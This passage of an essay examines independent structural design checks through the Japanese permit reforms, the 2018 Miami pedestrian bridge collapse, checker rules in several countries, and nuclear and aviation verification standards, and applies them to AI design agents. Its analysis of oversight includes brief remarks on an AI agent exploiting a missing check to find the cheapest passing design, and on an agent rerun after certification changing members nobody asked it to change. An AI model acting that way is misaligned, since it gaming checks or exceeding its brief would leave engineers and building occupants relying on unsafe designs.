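The amendments to the Building Standards Act also slowed construction permits badly. Much of the detail comes from *建築基準法等改正一年経過後の実情について* (2008), a collection of statements by the Japan Structural Consultants Association (JSCA). JSCA represents structural engineers, who had to do much of the extra work, so its account is one-sided, though specific. The ministry had not finished certifying software when the law took effect, and in August 2007 JSCA said that this was holding up applications. A member with a three-storey steel building heard that approval would take about three months. Another had to apply again after mixing up the south and east elevations, and some reviewers objected to differences in the last digit of a number.

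The delays persisted. Shimane Prefecture's *運用改善の内容*, a summary of later changes to the procedure, gives a review time of about 70 days for buildings that needed the second review, and a target of halving it. The changes let the two reviews run in parallel and cut about 90% of the items from a checklist that private inspection companies had to file.

JSCA's more serious criticism was that the second review was not serving its purpose. The association had expected one experienced engineer to judge another's decisions, but in December 2007 it said that reviewers spent much of their time on legal compliance and on what the documents did or did not state. After the scandal, JSCA had examined several hundred buildings and found some designs that were poor by current engineering standards but would pass a checklist based on the code, because they were not clearly illegal.

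JSCA also reported that some of the first reviewers had begun to leave their own checks to the second, and that applications often arrived with the first review unfinished. This reliance on the second reviewer weakens the case for adding one. In the earlier hypothetical firm, one careful check missed 30 out of 100 errors, and two independent checks that each found 70% missed 9. If the first reviewer relaxes and finds only 40%, the two together miss 18, so adding the second reviewer prevents 12 missed errors instead of 21.

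The rules could also affect the designs. Under the strict version the ministry proposed, a single contradiction could get an application rejected. JSCA warned that designers would protect themselves by putting less information on the drawings. It also feared that some would add slits between walls and frames just to simplify the calculations, even if the slits made the building less resistant to earthquakes.

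While the law was still a bill, JSCA argued that the new software certificate would encourage blind use of certified programs, because someone who could operate the software without understanding structures might still get a bad calculation approved. Some people had proposed a lighter review for designs made with certified software. JSCA pointed out that this would cover nearly all apartment blocks, the buildings that most needed a second check. Reviewers who know that a printout is protected against tampering may also trust it in ways the protection doesn't justify.

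The committee had also noticed that, under the old certification system, developers kept fixing bugs and updating their programs after the ministry had certified them, so engineers were using versions that nobody had tested. But requiring a new certificate for every correction would keep known bugs in use for longer. Regulators would face this choice between untested updates and delayed fixes more often with an AI design tool whose maker changes the underlying model several times a year.

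The second review has nevertheless continued, and it seems to pick up the kinds of modelling errors that the survey found. 日本建築行政会議's *構造計算適合性判定における指摘事項の事例等について*, the national conference of building officials' guide to common review comments, says that after 15 years reviewers still ask for further explanation or checks in many applications. Designers could avoid most of these requests by rechecking whether their assumptions make engineering sense and by explaining the parts of the design that the software could not represent. The requests do not show whether fewer errors now reach finished buildings. Repeating the original survey on a similar sample would give better evidence, and the ministry still recalculates samples of approved designs from time to time.

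### How far the comparison with AI holds

An engineer who reviews an AI-generated design may receive much the same thing as the Japanese reviewers did, a long, tidy file from a reputable tool, ending in a list of passed checks. A design agent can send its structural model to an analysis program that engineers have trusted for decades, but the program's reputation is no reason to trust the supports and loads that a language model chose. Automation bias could then lead the reviewer to miss errors, as it could have in Japan. There may also be no engineer who ran the calculation and privately worries about its assumptions.

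Aneha's case differs from an AI agent's mistake in intent. He knew that the buildings were too weak and arranged the evidence to hide this from reviewers. An agent that misreads a floor load is not trying to hide anything, and its mistake may be easy to see. Prison sentences and tamper-proof printouts address deliberate falsification but would do little about a misread load. An agent that searches for the cheapest design that passes is a less clear case, because it can exploit a missing check without anyone intending it.

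Aneha's deliberate fraud was in one way easier to detect than some errors by AI agents. His spliced files were inconsistent because they combined output from two different runs, so cross-checking the pages would have exposed the false column forces in Funabashi. Cross-checking would not expose a wrong floor load that an agent had carried consistently through its model, calculations and drawings.

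Aneha had done the calculations for about 205 buildings, and after he confessed, the authorities could check each one for the same fraud. Similarly, an engineer who finds a wrong default in an AI-generated design should ask which other designs came from the same tool and version. Both searches depend on someone having kept the records. In Japan the search took months, partly because local governments had no duty to keep the application files and had thrown some away.

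## The Florida bridge collapse and the rules for independent checkers

Florida's rules for unusual bridges were stricter than Japan's had been for apartment blocks. An outside firm had to verify the design using different software from the designer's, and could not just read through the calculations. A pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami nominally went through such a review. Its 174-foot main span fell onto traffic on 15 March 2018, five days after a crew had set it above an eight-lane road. The collapse killed one worker and five people in vehicles, and injured ten others.

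In *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, attributed the collapse to calculation errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers. It also found that an inadequate review by another firm, Louis Berger, had contributed.

### A joint that could slide

The bridge was a truss, a frame of straight members arranged in triangles. Most truss bridges are steel and have a truss along each side. This one was concrete, with a single line of members down the middle joining the deck to a canopy above, so if one joint failed, nothing else could carry its load. At the north end, a diagonal called member 11 met the deck at about 32 degrees, next to an upright called member 12.

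A sloping member in compression pushes on the deck in two directions. The horizontal part of the push tries to slide the joint off the end of the deck. The vertical part presses the joint down, and the resulting friction helps to hold it in place, together with steel bars that cross the joint. With the values FIGG chose, the American bridge code gives the resistance to sliding as

V = 0.9 × (A × f + P),

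where A is the area of the steel bars, f is the strength of the steel and P is the clamping force, the downward push on the joint. FIGG had 4.8 square inches of bars with a strength of 60 kips per square inch (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force, or 4.45 kN), which contributed 288 kips. It put the clamping force at 1,233 kips, so the resistance came to 1,369 kips. Its figure for the sliding force was 978 kips, and the joint therefore seemed to have 40% more strength than it needed.

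Both figures were wrong. FIGG calculated the clamping force by multiplying the bridge's own weight by 1.25 and adding the weight of a crowd of pedestrians. Designers increase loads this way to be cautious, but here the weight helped hold the joint together, so increasing it made the joint look stronger. The Federal Highway Administration, which did much of the technical work for the investigation, recalculated the clamping force as 967 kips. Four of its engineers built separate models of the span in different software, and all four found a sliding force almost twice FIGG's.

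| Force at the joint (kips) | FIGG's design | Recalculated after the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping force | 1,233 | 967 |
| Resistance to sliding | 1,369 | 1,130 |
| Sliding force | 978 | 1,806 to 1,846 |
| Sliding force as a share of resistance | 71% | 160% to 163% |

The error in the sliding force mattered more than the error in the resistance. If a reviewer had corrected the resistance to 1,130 kips but accepted the sliding force of 978 kips, the joint would still have passed. With the correct sliding force, it would have failed by about a third even with FIGG's inflated resistance. A reviewer who checked the strength formula line by line but took the force as given would therefore have approved the joint, much as a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would approve the earlier beam whose ends were wrongly treated as fixed.

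FIGG already had a better figure, 1,990 kips, from one of its own four models, which represented the finished two-span bridge. The firm designed the joint from two of the other models, and the NTSB could not determine why. The designers may not have used the figure because, in the finished bridge, a tower and a second span beyond the joint would have taken much of the push. Neither was in place on the day of the collapse.

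FIGG's consultants blamed the contractor for failing to roughen the surface of the joint. The NTSB agreed that the surface was smooth, but noted that FIGG's drawings of this joint did not specify roughening. It also concluded that even a roughened joint would have been too weak for its load.

### A full review for a reduced fee

FIGG had planned for a second FIGG office to check the first one's work and had not budgeted for an outside reviewer. In June 2016 the Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) told FIGG that a separate firm had to do the review, and FIGG asked for bids. Louis Berger bid $110,000, and two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger warned FIGG that a "lesser fee may be associated with less effort/value". The next day FIGG replied that the scope was unchanged but the fee was now $61,000, below the lowest bid. Louis Berger accepted the same day, and also cut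 its schedule from ten weeks to seven.

Louis Berger did less than its contract required, although the contract never reduced the scope. Its engineer used separate software to model the finished bridge as a single structure and calculated the forces in the members, but did not examine the joints or the stages of construction. The engineer told investigators about initially suggesting an analysis of the joints, but said the designer had not agreed to the budget and time. Analysing the construction stages would also have taken much more time than the agreement allowed.

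Louis Berger nevertheless sent sealed letters certifying that it had independently verified the plans and that they met all state and federal requirements. The first letter, on the foundations, is dated three days before the contract.

Louis Berger was also not qualified for the work. To review complex concrete bridges in Florida, a firm needed at least three licensed engineers, each with five years' experience of designing them. FDOT had turned down an application from Louis Berger's predecessor in 2013 because its engineers had not shown this experience. A processing error then put the firm on FDOT's online list of qualified reviewers, and Louis Berger told FIGG that it was qualified. Neither FIGG nor FDOT asked for the official letter that would have shown whether this was true.

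The review also came too late to influence the design. FIGG's nearly final plans for the main span were due five days after Louis Berger started work, and FDOT agreed to accept them without the review documents. A reviewer who finds a serious fault at that stage has to tell the client paying for the review that the project will be late.

Nobody reviewed the last change to the bridge. A crack appeared at the joint on 24 February, when the crew removed the temporary supports, and later cracks were more than 40 times wider than engineers usually accept. Two days before the collapse, according to ENR, a FIGG manager told the contractor twice that the cracks were not a safety issue. On 15 March, on FIGG's advice, a crew tightened the steel rods inside member 11. Because the member sloped, the tightening added about 1.6 times as much sliding force as clamping force, and the joint gave way. The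 NTSB concluded that the tightening was a change to the design and needed its own independent review. The university, the state, the contractor and the inspectors all knew about the cracks, but none closed the road. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that each organisation seemed to have assumed the bridge must be safe if the engineer of record was satisfied.

### What a full review would have calculated

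A reviewer could have found an inconsistency in FIGG's figures without a computer. The clamping force and the sliding force are the vertical and horizontal parts of the same push along member 11, so the member's slope fixes their ratio. At 31.8 degrees, the horizontal part is 1.61 times the vertical part, so a clamping force of 1,233 kips should have come with a sliding force of about 1,990 kips. FIGG had taken the two forces from different models, and they did not match. The same kind of mismatch exposed the spliced printouts in Japan. This check is approximate because member 12 also meets the deck at the joint, but a discrepancy of a factor of two still needs an explanation.

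A full review would have modelled the main span on its own, resting on its two supports, as well as the finished bridge. It would have found a sliding force of about 1,835 kips and a clamping force of about 967. The reviewer could then have worked out how much steel the joint needed:

0.9 × (60 × A + 967) = 1,835, so A = 17.9 square inches.

FIGG's design had 4.8 square inches of reinforcing steel in the joint. The NTSB found that the joint needed about 13 square inches more, and noted that it would probably have had to be larger to fit the bars.

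Louis Berger had already done the most laborious part of this work by modeling the forces in the members. In FIGG's own model of the finished bridge, the force in member 11 was large enough to reveal the problem. Resolving that force into its two components and checking the joint would probably have taken a few hours. Checking every joint at every stage would have taken much longer, so the budget was a constraint, but it does not explain why nobody checked the most heavily loaded joints.

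The NTSB made 11 recommendations. It asked FDOT to require reviewers to check the forces at every joint of such bridges and to prove their qualifications before certifying a design. It also asked for rules that would close a bridge and the road beneath it as soon as structural cracks appear during construction. These changes are sensible, but none of the 11 recommendations changes who hires the reviewer or who sets the fee. The state's manual already called for an independent verification of the whole design, and Louis Berger's engineer knew that the joints needed checking. A longer list of required tasks would have made skipping that check harder to excuse, but the designer could still have bargained the fee down.

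### Singapore's accredited checkers

Singapore reformed its checking system after the six-storey building that housed the Hotel New World collapsed on 15 March 1986, killing 33 people. The official inquiry found that the structural calculation had left out the building's own weight.

This is a large omission in a concrete building. A floor slab 150 mm thick weighs about 3.6 kN per square metre, while people and furniture in a hotel bedroom might add 2 kN. A designer who counts only the people and furniture leaves out almost two thirds of the load on the floor, even before adding the walls and columns. The hotel nevertheless stood for about 15 years. A checker would have found the error at once by working out the loads again, but could have missed it by only rechecking the designer's arithmetic.

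Under Singapore's *Building Control Act 1989*, the developer must appoint an accredited checker as well as a designer. The checker, and the checker's firm, must have had no part in designing or building the project and no financial interest in it. The Act does not count the checking fee as such an interest, so the developer can pay the checker directly. Because the developer appoints the checker, the designer cannot choose its own reviewer as FIGG did, but a developer can still look for a checker who is cheap and undemanding.

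Singapore's *Building Control (Accredited Checkers and Accredited Checking Organisations) Regulations* (1989) require the checker to make original calculations and list 16 tasks. The checker must check the loads, find out the assumptions and limitations of the designer's software, and analyse the foundations, all key structural elements and all connections. The checker then sends the calculations to the Commissioner of Building Control with the certificate. Under these rules, a reviewer who skipped the joints, as Louis Berger did, would have had to submit a file with no joint calculations. The rules are less explicit about construction stages. The certificate mentions construction loads where they apply, but the list of tasks does not require a separate model of each stage.

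The requirement covers all building works except minor works exempted by the regulations, and the text on Singapore Statutes Online counts bridges as buildings. Checkers need at least ten years' professional experience in Singapore. For projects worth more than S$10 million, or another figure specified by the minister, the checker must belong to an accredited organisation with at least four other engineers. The Building and Construction Authority's *Register of Accredited Checkers In Accredited Checking Organisations* (2026) includes checkers at large design consultancies such as AECOM and Arup. These checkers are likely to be highly competent, but firms that also design buildings may check each other's work, which could make them reluctant to be strict.

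The commissioner can approve plans based on the certificate without checking the calculations, though the office may carry out random checks. Singapore therefore relies heavily on the checker, who faces a fine of up to S$100,000, up to two years in prison, or both for failing to do the required check. A developer can replace a checker who refuses to sign, but whenever a checker resigns or is dismissed, the developer must appoint a replacement and notify the commissioner within seven days.

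In 2004, a deep excavation for a metro line beside Singapore's Nicoll Highway collapsed, killing four people. The connections between the temporary walls and the steel struts that held them apart were too weak. The collapse exposed a gap in what the checking system covered, and Singapore then added specialist checkers for tunnels and deep excavations.

### Germany and Britain

Germany has used state-recognised checking engineers, or *Prüfingenieure*, since the 1920s. Each of its 16 states has its own building law, based on a common model. In some states the building authority appoints the checking engineer, while in others the owner does, at least for some buildings. The owner pays in either case, but a public scale sets the fee based on the building's value and the difficulty of its structure. The model rules forbid discounts, so a German designer could not have told the checker to do a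 $110,000 review for $61,000.

Checking engineers must confirm that the structural calculations are complete and correct, and usually inspect some of the construction. German rules leave more to the checker's judgement than Singapore's. The checker decides which parts to recalculate, often by comparing the designer's computer results with those from different software. The model building code requires a check for buildings with a floor more than seven metres above the ground. For lower buildings and some other structures, whether a check is needed depends on a list of risk criteria, and small houses are exempt. Public roads and railways have separate rules.

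A legal requirement helps only if someone enforces it. In January 2006, the snow-covered roof of an ice rink in Bad Reichenhall, Bavaria, collapsed and killed 15 people. Moisture had weakened an unsuitable glue in the timber beams. The calculations for the roof also contained errors, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked them.

The British trunk-road rules described earlier set the level of checking by risk, and a novel concrete truss over a busy road would almost certainly need checking by a separate organisation. The design side usually proposes the checker and pays them through the project's contracts, but the highway authority must approve the choice. The British system is the strictest of the three national systems about keeping the designer's and checker's calculations separate.

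| System | Who appoints the checker | Who sets the fee | What the checker must recalculate | Structures covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida (2016) | The designer | Bargaining with the designer | The whole design, with different software, but joints not named | Complex or unusual bridges |
| Singapore | The developer | Agreement with the developer | Loads, all key elements and all connections | All but minor works |
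| Germany | The building authority or the owner, depending on the state | A public scale | Whatever the checker needs to confirm the calculations | Taller buildings, and others by risk |
| British trunk roads | Usually the design side, with the highway authority's agreement | Agreement within the project | The design, with a separate model for higher categories | All highway structures, graded by risk |

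Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how many errors each system catches. Collapses are too rare to use for ranking the systems, and the countries differ in building methods and in how they train engineers. The cases are better evidence of how a check can fail than of which country has the best rules.

### What makes a check independent

The Miami review met one of the usual tests of independence, since Louis Berger was a separate firm and built its own model in different software. This would have protected the bridge from a bug in FIGG's software or a mistake in its input files, but Louis Berger's model did not cover the part of the design that was at fault. A separate model is still necessary, and the checker has to build it from the drawings and the brief. A checker who copied the designer's loads would have missed the error at the Hotel New World.

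An independent check must also cover the full scope of the design, including connections, temporary stages and any changes during construction. Both the Hyatt Regency walkways and the Miami bridge failed at a connection that nobody had properly checked. A reviewer may have good reason to leave something out, but should then say so in the certificate. If Louis Berger had stated in its letter that it had not examined the joints, FDOT could have asked who had.

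The checker needs to be competent in the type of structure being checked. An engineer who mostly designs ordinary girder bridges might not know that the joints are the critical part of a concrete truss. Someone other than the checker should confirm this competence, because a firm that wants the work has a reason to overstate its experience.

Time also matters, and in practice it depends on the fee. An engineer who has agreed to a fixed fee loses money on every extra hour of checking. Since a certificate doesn't show how many hours the check took, a firm that checks thoroughly will tend to lose work to one that does not. The German fee scale removes the need to skimp on checking to win the job, but it doesn't guarantee a careful check, because a lazy reviewer can still collect the full fee.

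Finally, the checker needs the power to stop the project by refusing to certify the design, and the designer should not be able to get around a refusal by hiring another checker. Louis Berger could have withheld its letters, but FIGG was its client and might not have hired it again. Singapore makes the certificate a condition of approval and requires developers to report a change of checker. German authorities go further when they appoint the checker themselves, because neither the designer nor the owner can then choose a more lenient one.

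These conditions depend on one another. A competent checker with too little time will examine only part of the design. Even with enough time, a checker who has no power to reject the design can only object in writing. Adding another checker doesn't make up for a missing condition and may make matters worse, as it did in Japan when the first reviewers began to rely on the second review.

### Whether a second AI system can be the checker

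Permit offices have started to use AI to check plans, but mostly for simpler questions than whether a structure will stand. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California's governor announced that the city and county would receive software from Archistar that uses image recognition and coded rules to compare house plans with zoning and building requirements before owners apply for permits. San José began a pilot in 2025 that looks for missing information in applications to build small second homes on residential plots. Staff in both places still decide whether to issue permits. These tools can save weeks of correspondence over a missing dimension or a wall too close to the boundary, but they do not build a structural model.

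Singapore has automated more of its process. Since October 2025, large new projects have had to use CORENET X, a government platform that takes digital building models and runs some compliance checks automatically, but it has not replaced accredited checkers. Japan scheduled a new procedure for April 2026 that lets applicants skip some checks for consistency between drawings if they export all the drawings from one digital model. This is a reasonable way to handle mismatched drawings, but it does not address a wrong support or floor load in the model itself.

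No permit office seems to let an AI system certify a structure by itself. In principle, though, an AI checker could meet some of the conditions better than Louis Berger did. It could check every joint at every stage of construction for little more than the cost of checking one, so nobody would have to leave out the joints to save money, and a low fee or short deadline would matter much less. An agent that received only the drawings and the brief, and ran its own structural model in an analysis program, could have found the sliding force in the Miami joint in minutes. Asking a language model for a verdict based only on the dimensions would be a much weaker check, as shown by the experiment in which more than half of the accepted designs failed to comply.

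It is harder to be sure that the second AI's model is truly separate. Even tools built on different language models may have learned the same habits from the same textbooks and example files, so a firm can't assume their errors are unrelated. Planting faults would show how often both tools miss the same ones.

An AI checker's competence would also need to be tested on each type of structure. FDOT judged Louis Berger's predecessor by its engineers' past projects. An AI system has no comparable record, and its maker may replace the underlying model between projects. A regulator could instead require each version to pass tests on a set of structures, including unusual ones, because a tool that did well on ordinary frames would not have shown that it could check a concrete truss with a single line of members.

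The power to refuse is the hardest condition for an AI checker to meet. A program can report that a joint fails, but the designer may be able to run the check again, reword the input or try another tool. Suppose an AI checker catches a particular fault in 90% of runs, and each run is independent. A designer who runs it ten times and submits only the best report has a 65% chance of getting at least one report that misses the fault (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Few designers would do this cynically, but many would rerun a check they believed was mistaken. The permit office could prevent this by running the checker itself, or by requiring a record of every run and an explanation of every failure.

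An AI system also cannot lose a licence or go to prison. Singapore's penalties, if they work, do so because the checker fears them, so they would not deter a program. A program has no fee or client of its own to bias its checks, but its maker has clients. If designers choose the checking tool, a maker whose product rejects many designs may lose sales to one whose product is more lenient. Public authorities would therefore have to choose the tools or set the standard for them, for the same reason that some German authorities appoint the checking engineer.

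For now, an AI system is best suited to doing the checker's calculations. A human checker independent of both the designer's firm and the software maker could decide what the AI must examine, investigate differences between its model and the designer's, and sign or refuse. This would have helped an honest reviewer in Miami who had too little time, but not if the reviewer had signed the certificate anyway.

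### What full checks cost

A full independent check is cheap for a structure like the Miami bridge. Louis Berger's original bid was less than 1% of the project's cost of about $14 million, and FIGG's reduction saved $49,000. American transport officials value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess safety measures, which puts the six deaths at over $60 million. On that basis, the extra $49,000 would have been worth spending if it had at least a one in 1,200 chance of preventing the collapse. A check on a new type of bridge with no backup if one joint fails, built over a busy road, would easily meet that threshold.

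The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for a small house. Suppose a full check costs $5,000 and a collapse would probably kill one person. The check is worth its cost only if it has at least a one in 2,000 chance of preventing a collapse, and a house built in a familiar way almost certainly has a lower chance of collapsing than that even without the check. It is therefore sensible to set the level of checking by risk. But this depends on someone grading the structure correctly, and a designer who wants to avoid an outside check has a reason to describe a structure as ordinary.

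Delay is often a bigger objection than the fee. Since 2023, builders of new high-rise housing in England have needed approval from a building safety regulator before they start work. The regulator's target is 12 weeks, but in 2025 decisions often took well over half a year, partly because the regulator had too few qualified reviewers and partly because many applications were incomplete. The second review in Japan caused similar delays. A country that suddenly requires independent checks for many more buildings will not have enough experienced checkers, and may end up with long queues or with checkers who, like Louis Berger, take on work they are not qualified to do.

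AI design could make this shortage worse, because it lets firms produce many more designs with the same number of engineers. But a client builds only one of the options, so the independent checker needs to examine only that one. Automated checks can eliminate most of the others, since wrongly rejecting a good design does little harm beyond a missed opportunity. The checker would need a fixed version of the chosen design. If the firm runs the agent again after certification, the certificate no longer applies, because the agent may have changed members and joints that nobody asked it to change.

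## Design verification in nuclear plants and aircraft software

The rules for checking buildings and bridges are mostly about people, such as who appoints the checker and how independent the checker must be of the designer. They give less guidance on when anyone may rely on the designer's software. Nuclear and aircraft engineers have had to settle that question because they use programs for safety-critical work that nobody could repeat by hand. Their rules predate AI design agents but are precise enough to apply to them.

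### Verification in American nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have to meet 18 quality assurance criteria, which the government adopted in 1970. Criterion III, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50*, requires someone to verify that a design is adequate, for example through a design review, an alternative or simplified calculation, or a test. The verifier may work for the same organisation as the designers but can't be one of them.

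In a design review, the verifier reads the documents and checks, for instance, whether the designers chose the right inputs and made reasonable assumptions. An alternative calculation reaches the answer by another method, which can be cruder than the original, such as working out wL²/8 by hand for the earlier beam with wrongly fixed ends. A test that replaces the other methods has to subject a prototype to the worst design conditions. Nuclear engineers can do this with a valve or an electrical cabinet, but structural engineers can't do it with a whole office building, so they depend on reviews and calculations.

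Many of the detailed rules for verifying nuclear plant designs come from NQA-1, a standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses. Under NQA-1, a verifier who makes an alternative calculation must also review the assumptions, input data and computer program behind the original, so reusing the designer's loads without checking them is not enough.

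NQA-1 lets the designer's supervisor verify a design if the supervisor did not set the design inputs, prescribe a single approach or rule out particular options. A supervisor who did any of these things may verify the design only if nobody else in the organisation is competent to do it. Cursory reviews by supervisors do not count as verification. Older NRC guidance was stricter. It allowed an immediate supervisor to verify a design only as an exception, and management had to approve the written reasons beforehand.

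This rule would exclude many of the engineers who review AI-generated designs. An engineer who writes the brief for a design agent has set its inputs, and one who directs the agent closely enough to be in responsible charge has probably chosen the approach as well. At a nuclear plant, someone else would normally verify the result. In a small structural firm, that could be a colleague who had no part in the design.

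The plant's owner can hire others to run its quality assurance programme but remains responsible for it, according to Appendix B on CustomsMobile. The owner must also keep design records for the life of the plant under the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR 50 App A*. NQA-1 requires those records to identify the verifier and give the results. It also requires designers to document their calculations in enough detail that a qualified person can check them without consulting whoever made them. This would be a good requirement for AI-generated designs, which may have no human author to consult. The US Department of Energy, which runs its own nuclear sites, has a similar standard for design changes, *Configuration Management* (2003). It requires the verifier to check the calculations and to confirm that the designers identified the inputs and constraints correctly.

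These rules did not prevent a serious error at Diablo Canyon, a Californian plant with two reactors whose layouts partly mirror each other. In September 1981, days after the first unit received a low-power operating licence, the owner discovered that engineers had used a diagram of the second unit in earthquake calculations for the first. The NRC suspended the licence, and an outside review found many more errors. Criterion III already required procedures for reviewing and releasing documents that pass between design organisations, but the owner had not controlled its consultants' work well enough. A design agent that misreads its brief makes a similar mistake, since its calculations may be correct for a different building.

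### How nuclear engineers accept bought-in software

Nuclear designers buy much of their analysis software. NQA-1 lets them establish that a program is acceptable either by verifying it in advance or by verifying its results each time they use it. To verify it in advance, engineers must show that the program solves its equations correctly within stated limits and that those equations represent the physical problem at hand. The second requirement corresponds to validation in the earlier beam example, and engineers must repeat it for each job because the physical problem changes.

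If a program's maker did not develop it under a nuclear quality programme, it must go through a process called commercial-grade dedication before a plant can use it. The NRC's *Acceptance of Commercial-Grade Design and Analysis Computer Programs for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) introduced guidance on this process for design software. *Regulatory Guide 1.231* (Jackson, 2017) includes structural design and finite element analysis in its list of uses, so the guidance covers the kinds of program that structural engineers use every day.

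The method comes from a guideline by EPRI, the American power industry's research institute. The buyer first works out how a wrong result could affect the plant. If the program has a safety function, the buyer lists its critical characteristics, the properties it needs to perform that function. For a frame analysis program, these might include accurate bending moments for a given range of spans and a warning when a structure is unstable. The buyer then confirms each characteristic, usually by running problems with known answers or by auditing how the maker controls its work. The buyer accepts a specific version of the program for a specific use. In Japan, by contrast, reviewers treated a program's certificate as evidence about the building.

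### How aviation matches rigour to consequences

Developers of aircraft software follow a standard called DO-178C, which sets objectives such as showing that the code meets its requirements. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells applicants to satisfy all the objectives for their software's level. A separate safety assessment determines that level from the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft.

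| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety, possibly with serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: for example, a change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

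Published counts for the last column differ. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, gives figures that are three higher at each of Levels A to D. The lower figures fit better with *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), which was written for the US aviation regulator and sets out the argument implicit in DO-178C. *Explicate '78* lists 13 technical objectives that need independence at Level B, and another five in quality assurance bring the total to 18.

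Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives and differ mainly in independence and in how thoroughly developers must test. Suppose an alarm depends on six conditions, each true or false, which gives 64 possible combinations. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At Level B, they must also make the alarm both sound and stay silent. At Level A, they must show that each of the six conditions can change the outcome by itself. According to *DO-178C demystified* by LDRA, another maker of testing tools, this takes as few as seven well-chosen tests.

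Independence in DO-178C means that someone other than the developer verifies the work. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* explains that the verifier need not work for another company or report to a different manager. The aim is to stop one misunderstanding from affecting both the software and its verification. At the higher levels, therefore, the person who writes a piece of code may not also write the detailed tests for it. A tool can replace the human verifier if it does an equivalent job.

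Developers who meet every DO-178C objective can still produce dangerous software. Holloway and Graydon point out that the standard's argument relies on correct requirements and a sound safety assessment, both of which come from outside the standard. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when these are wrong. In two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, as its requirements specified. Boeing's safety assessment had rated unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Similarly, a structural frame can pass every check and still be unsafe if the engineer verified it against the wrong floor load.

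It is also unclear why the standard has 18 independent objectives at Level B. Holloway and Graydon report that the experts who revised it agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but disagreed about why, and disagreed even more about which levels they should apply to. The numbers are therefore a negotiated judgement. Structural engineers could adopt the idea of matching rigour to consequences, but they have no good reason to copy the number of objectives.

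IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdown controls, applies the same idea to the people who assess whether a system is safe. If a failure could cause only minor injuries, the assessor can be any competent person who had no part in the work. If it could kill several people, the assessor must come from at least a separate department. A separate organisation is more appropriate if the design is complex, if the design or technology is new, or if the developers lack experience of similar work. An AI-generated frame for a ten-storey building would need an assessor from a separate organisation for its novelty alone. If very many people could die, the assessor must come from a separate organisation.

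### When a tool needs its own evidence

Aircraft developers also use programs to write and check their code, and DO-178C sometimes requires them to qualify such a tool, which means proving that it is trustworthy. According to a paper from FAS, a forum on aeronautical software, they must do this if they use the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a process in the standard and do not verify its output. For example, a program might turn diagrams of a control system into code. Engineers don't need to qualify the program if they review and test that code as they would a colleague's, but they do if they skip the review because the program has always been reliable. The evidence for qualification must give at least as much confidence as the process that the tool replaced, according to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

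The amount of evidence depends on what the tool does, under three criteria:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
2. The tool checks something and could miss an error, and the developers also use its results to justify dropping other work.
3. The tool checks something and could miss an error, but the developers do not use its results to drop any other work.

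For example, a program that searches code for possible divisions by zero meets the third criterion if it only replaces a manual search. It meets the second if the developers also cite its clean report to justify skipping some of their tests. The companion standard DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. Rapita Systems shows how the criterion and the software's level together determine the qualification level.

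| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, with other work dropped | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error in its own check only | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The maker of a TQL-1 tool must develop it about as rigorously as Level A aircraft software. For TQL-5, the user mostly has to define what the tool must do and show by testing that it does. Checking tools get less stringent levels because their failures cause harm only if the software already contains an error.

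The same rule applies to the programs that a maker uses to develop or verify a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4, as FAS explains in another paper. A maker therefore can't establish trust in an unqualified program by having another unqualified program approve its output.

### An AI agent designs a ten-storey frame

Suppose an agent designs the frame and connections of a ten-storey office building that measures 30 m by 18 m, with columns on a 6 m grid. The frame has 24 columns on each storey and 38 beams at each level, or 620 members in all. A collapse could kill everyone inside, so the nearest aviation equivalent is Level A. The agent's choices become part of the building, so the agent is a tool that can insert an error. If the firm relied on those choices without verifying them, the agent would need the equivalent of TQL-1.

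The firm can avoid this by fully verifying the design. A verifier who did not write the brief would work out the loads from the drawings and the building's intended use, build a separate model, and compare the forces in all 620 members. They would also have to check the connections, the foundations and the temporary stages of construction. If this work covers everything the structure's safety depends on, the firm needs no evidence about the agent, because the verifier is checking a fixed set of drawings, even if the agent would produce a different frame tomorrow.

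A simplified calculation can cover some of this quickly. An interior column on the ground floor supports 36 m² at each of ten levels. With a dead load of 7 kN/m² and the office live load of 2.4 kN/m², the factored load is 1.2 × 7 + 1.6 × 2.4, or 12.24 kN/m². If the verifier treats the roof as another floor and ignores any permitted reduction in live load, the column carries about 4,410 kN. If the agent's model gave 2,500 kN, the verifier would know at once that something was missing.

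The same calculation could miss an error in the building's assumed use. If the agent had used the live load for private rooms in flats, 40 pounds per square foot (1.92 kN/m²), it would have calculated a column load of about 4,130 kN. That is 6% less than the hand calculation, within the 10% difference that STRUCTURE magazine treats as reassuring. The verifier would find the error by comparing the floor load in the model with the brief, which takes less time than the calculation. NQA-1's requirement to review the inputs as well as the result is therefore worth copying.

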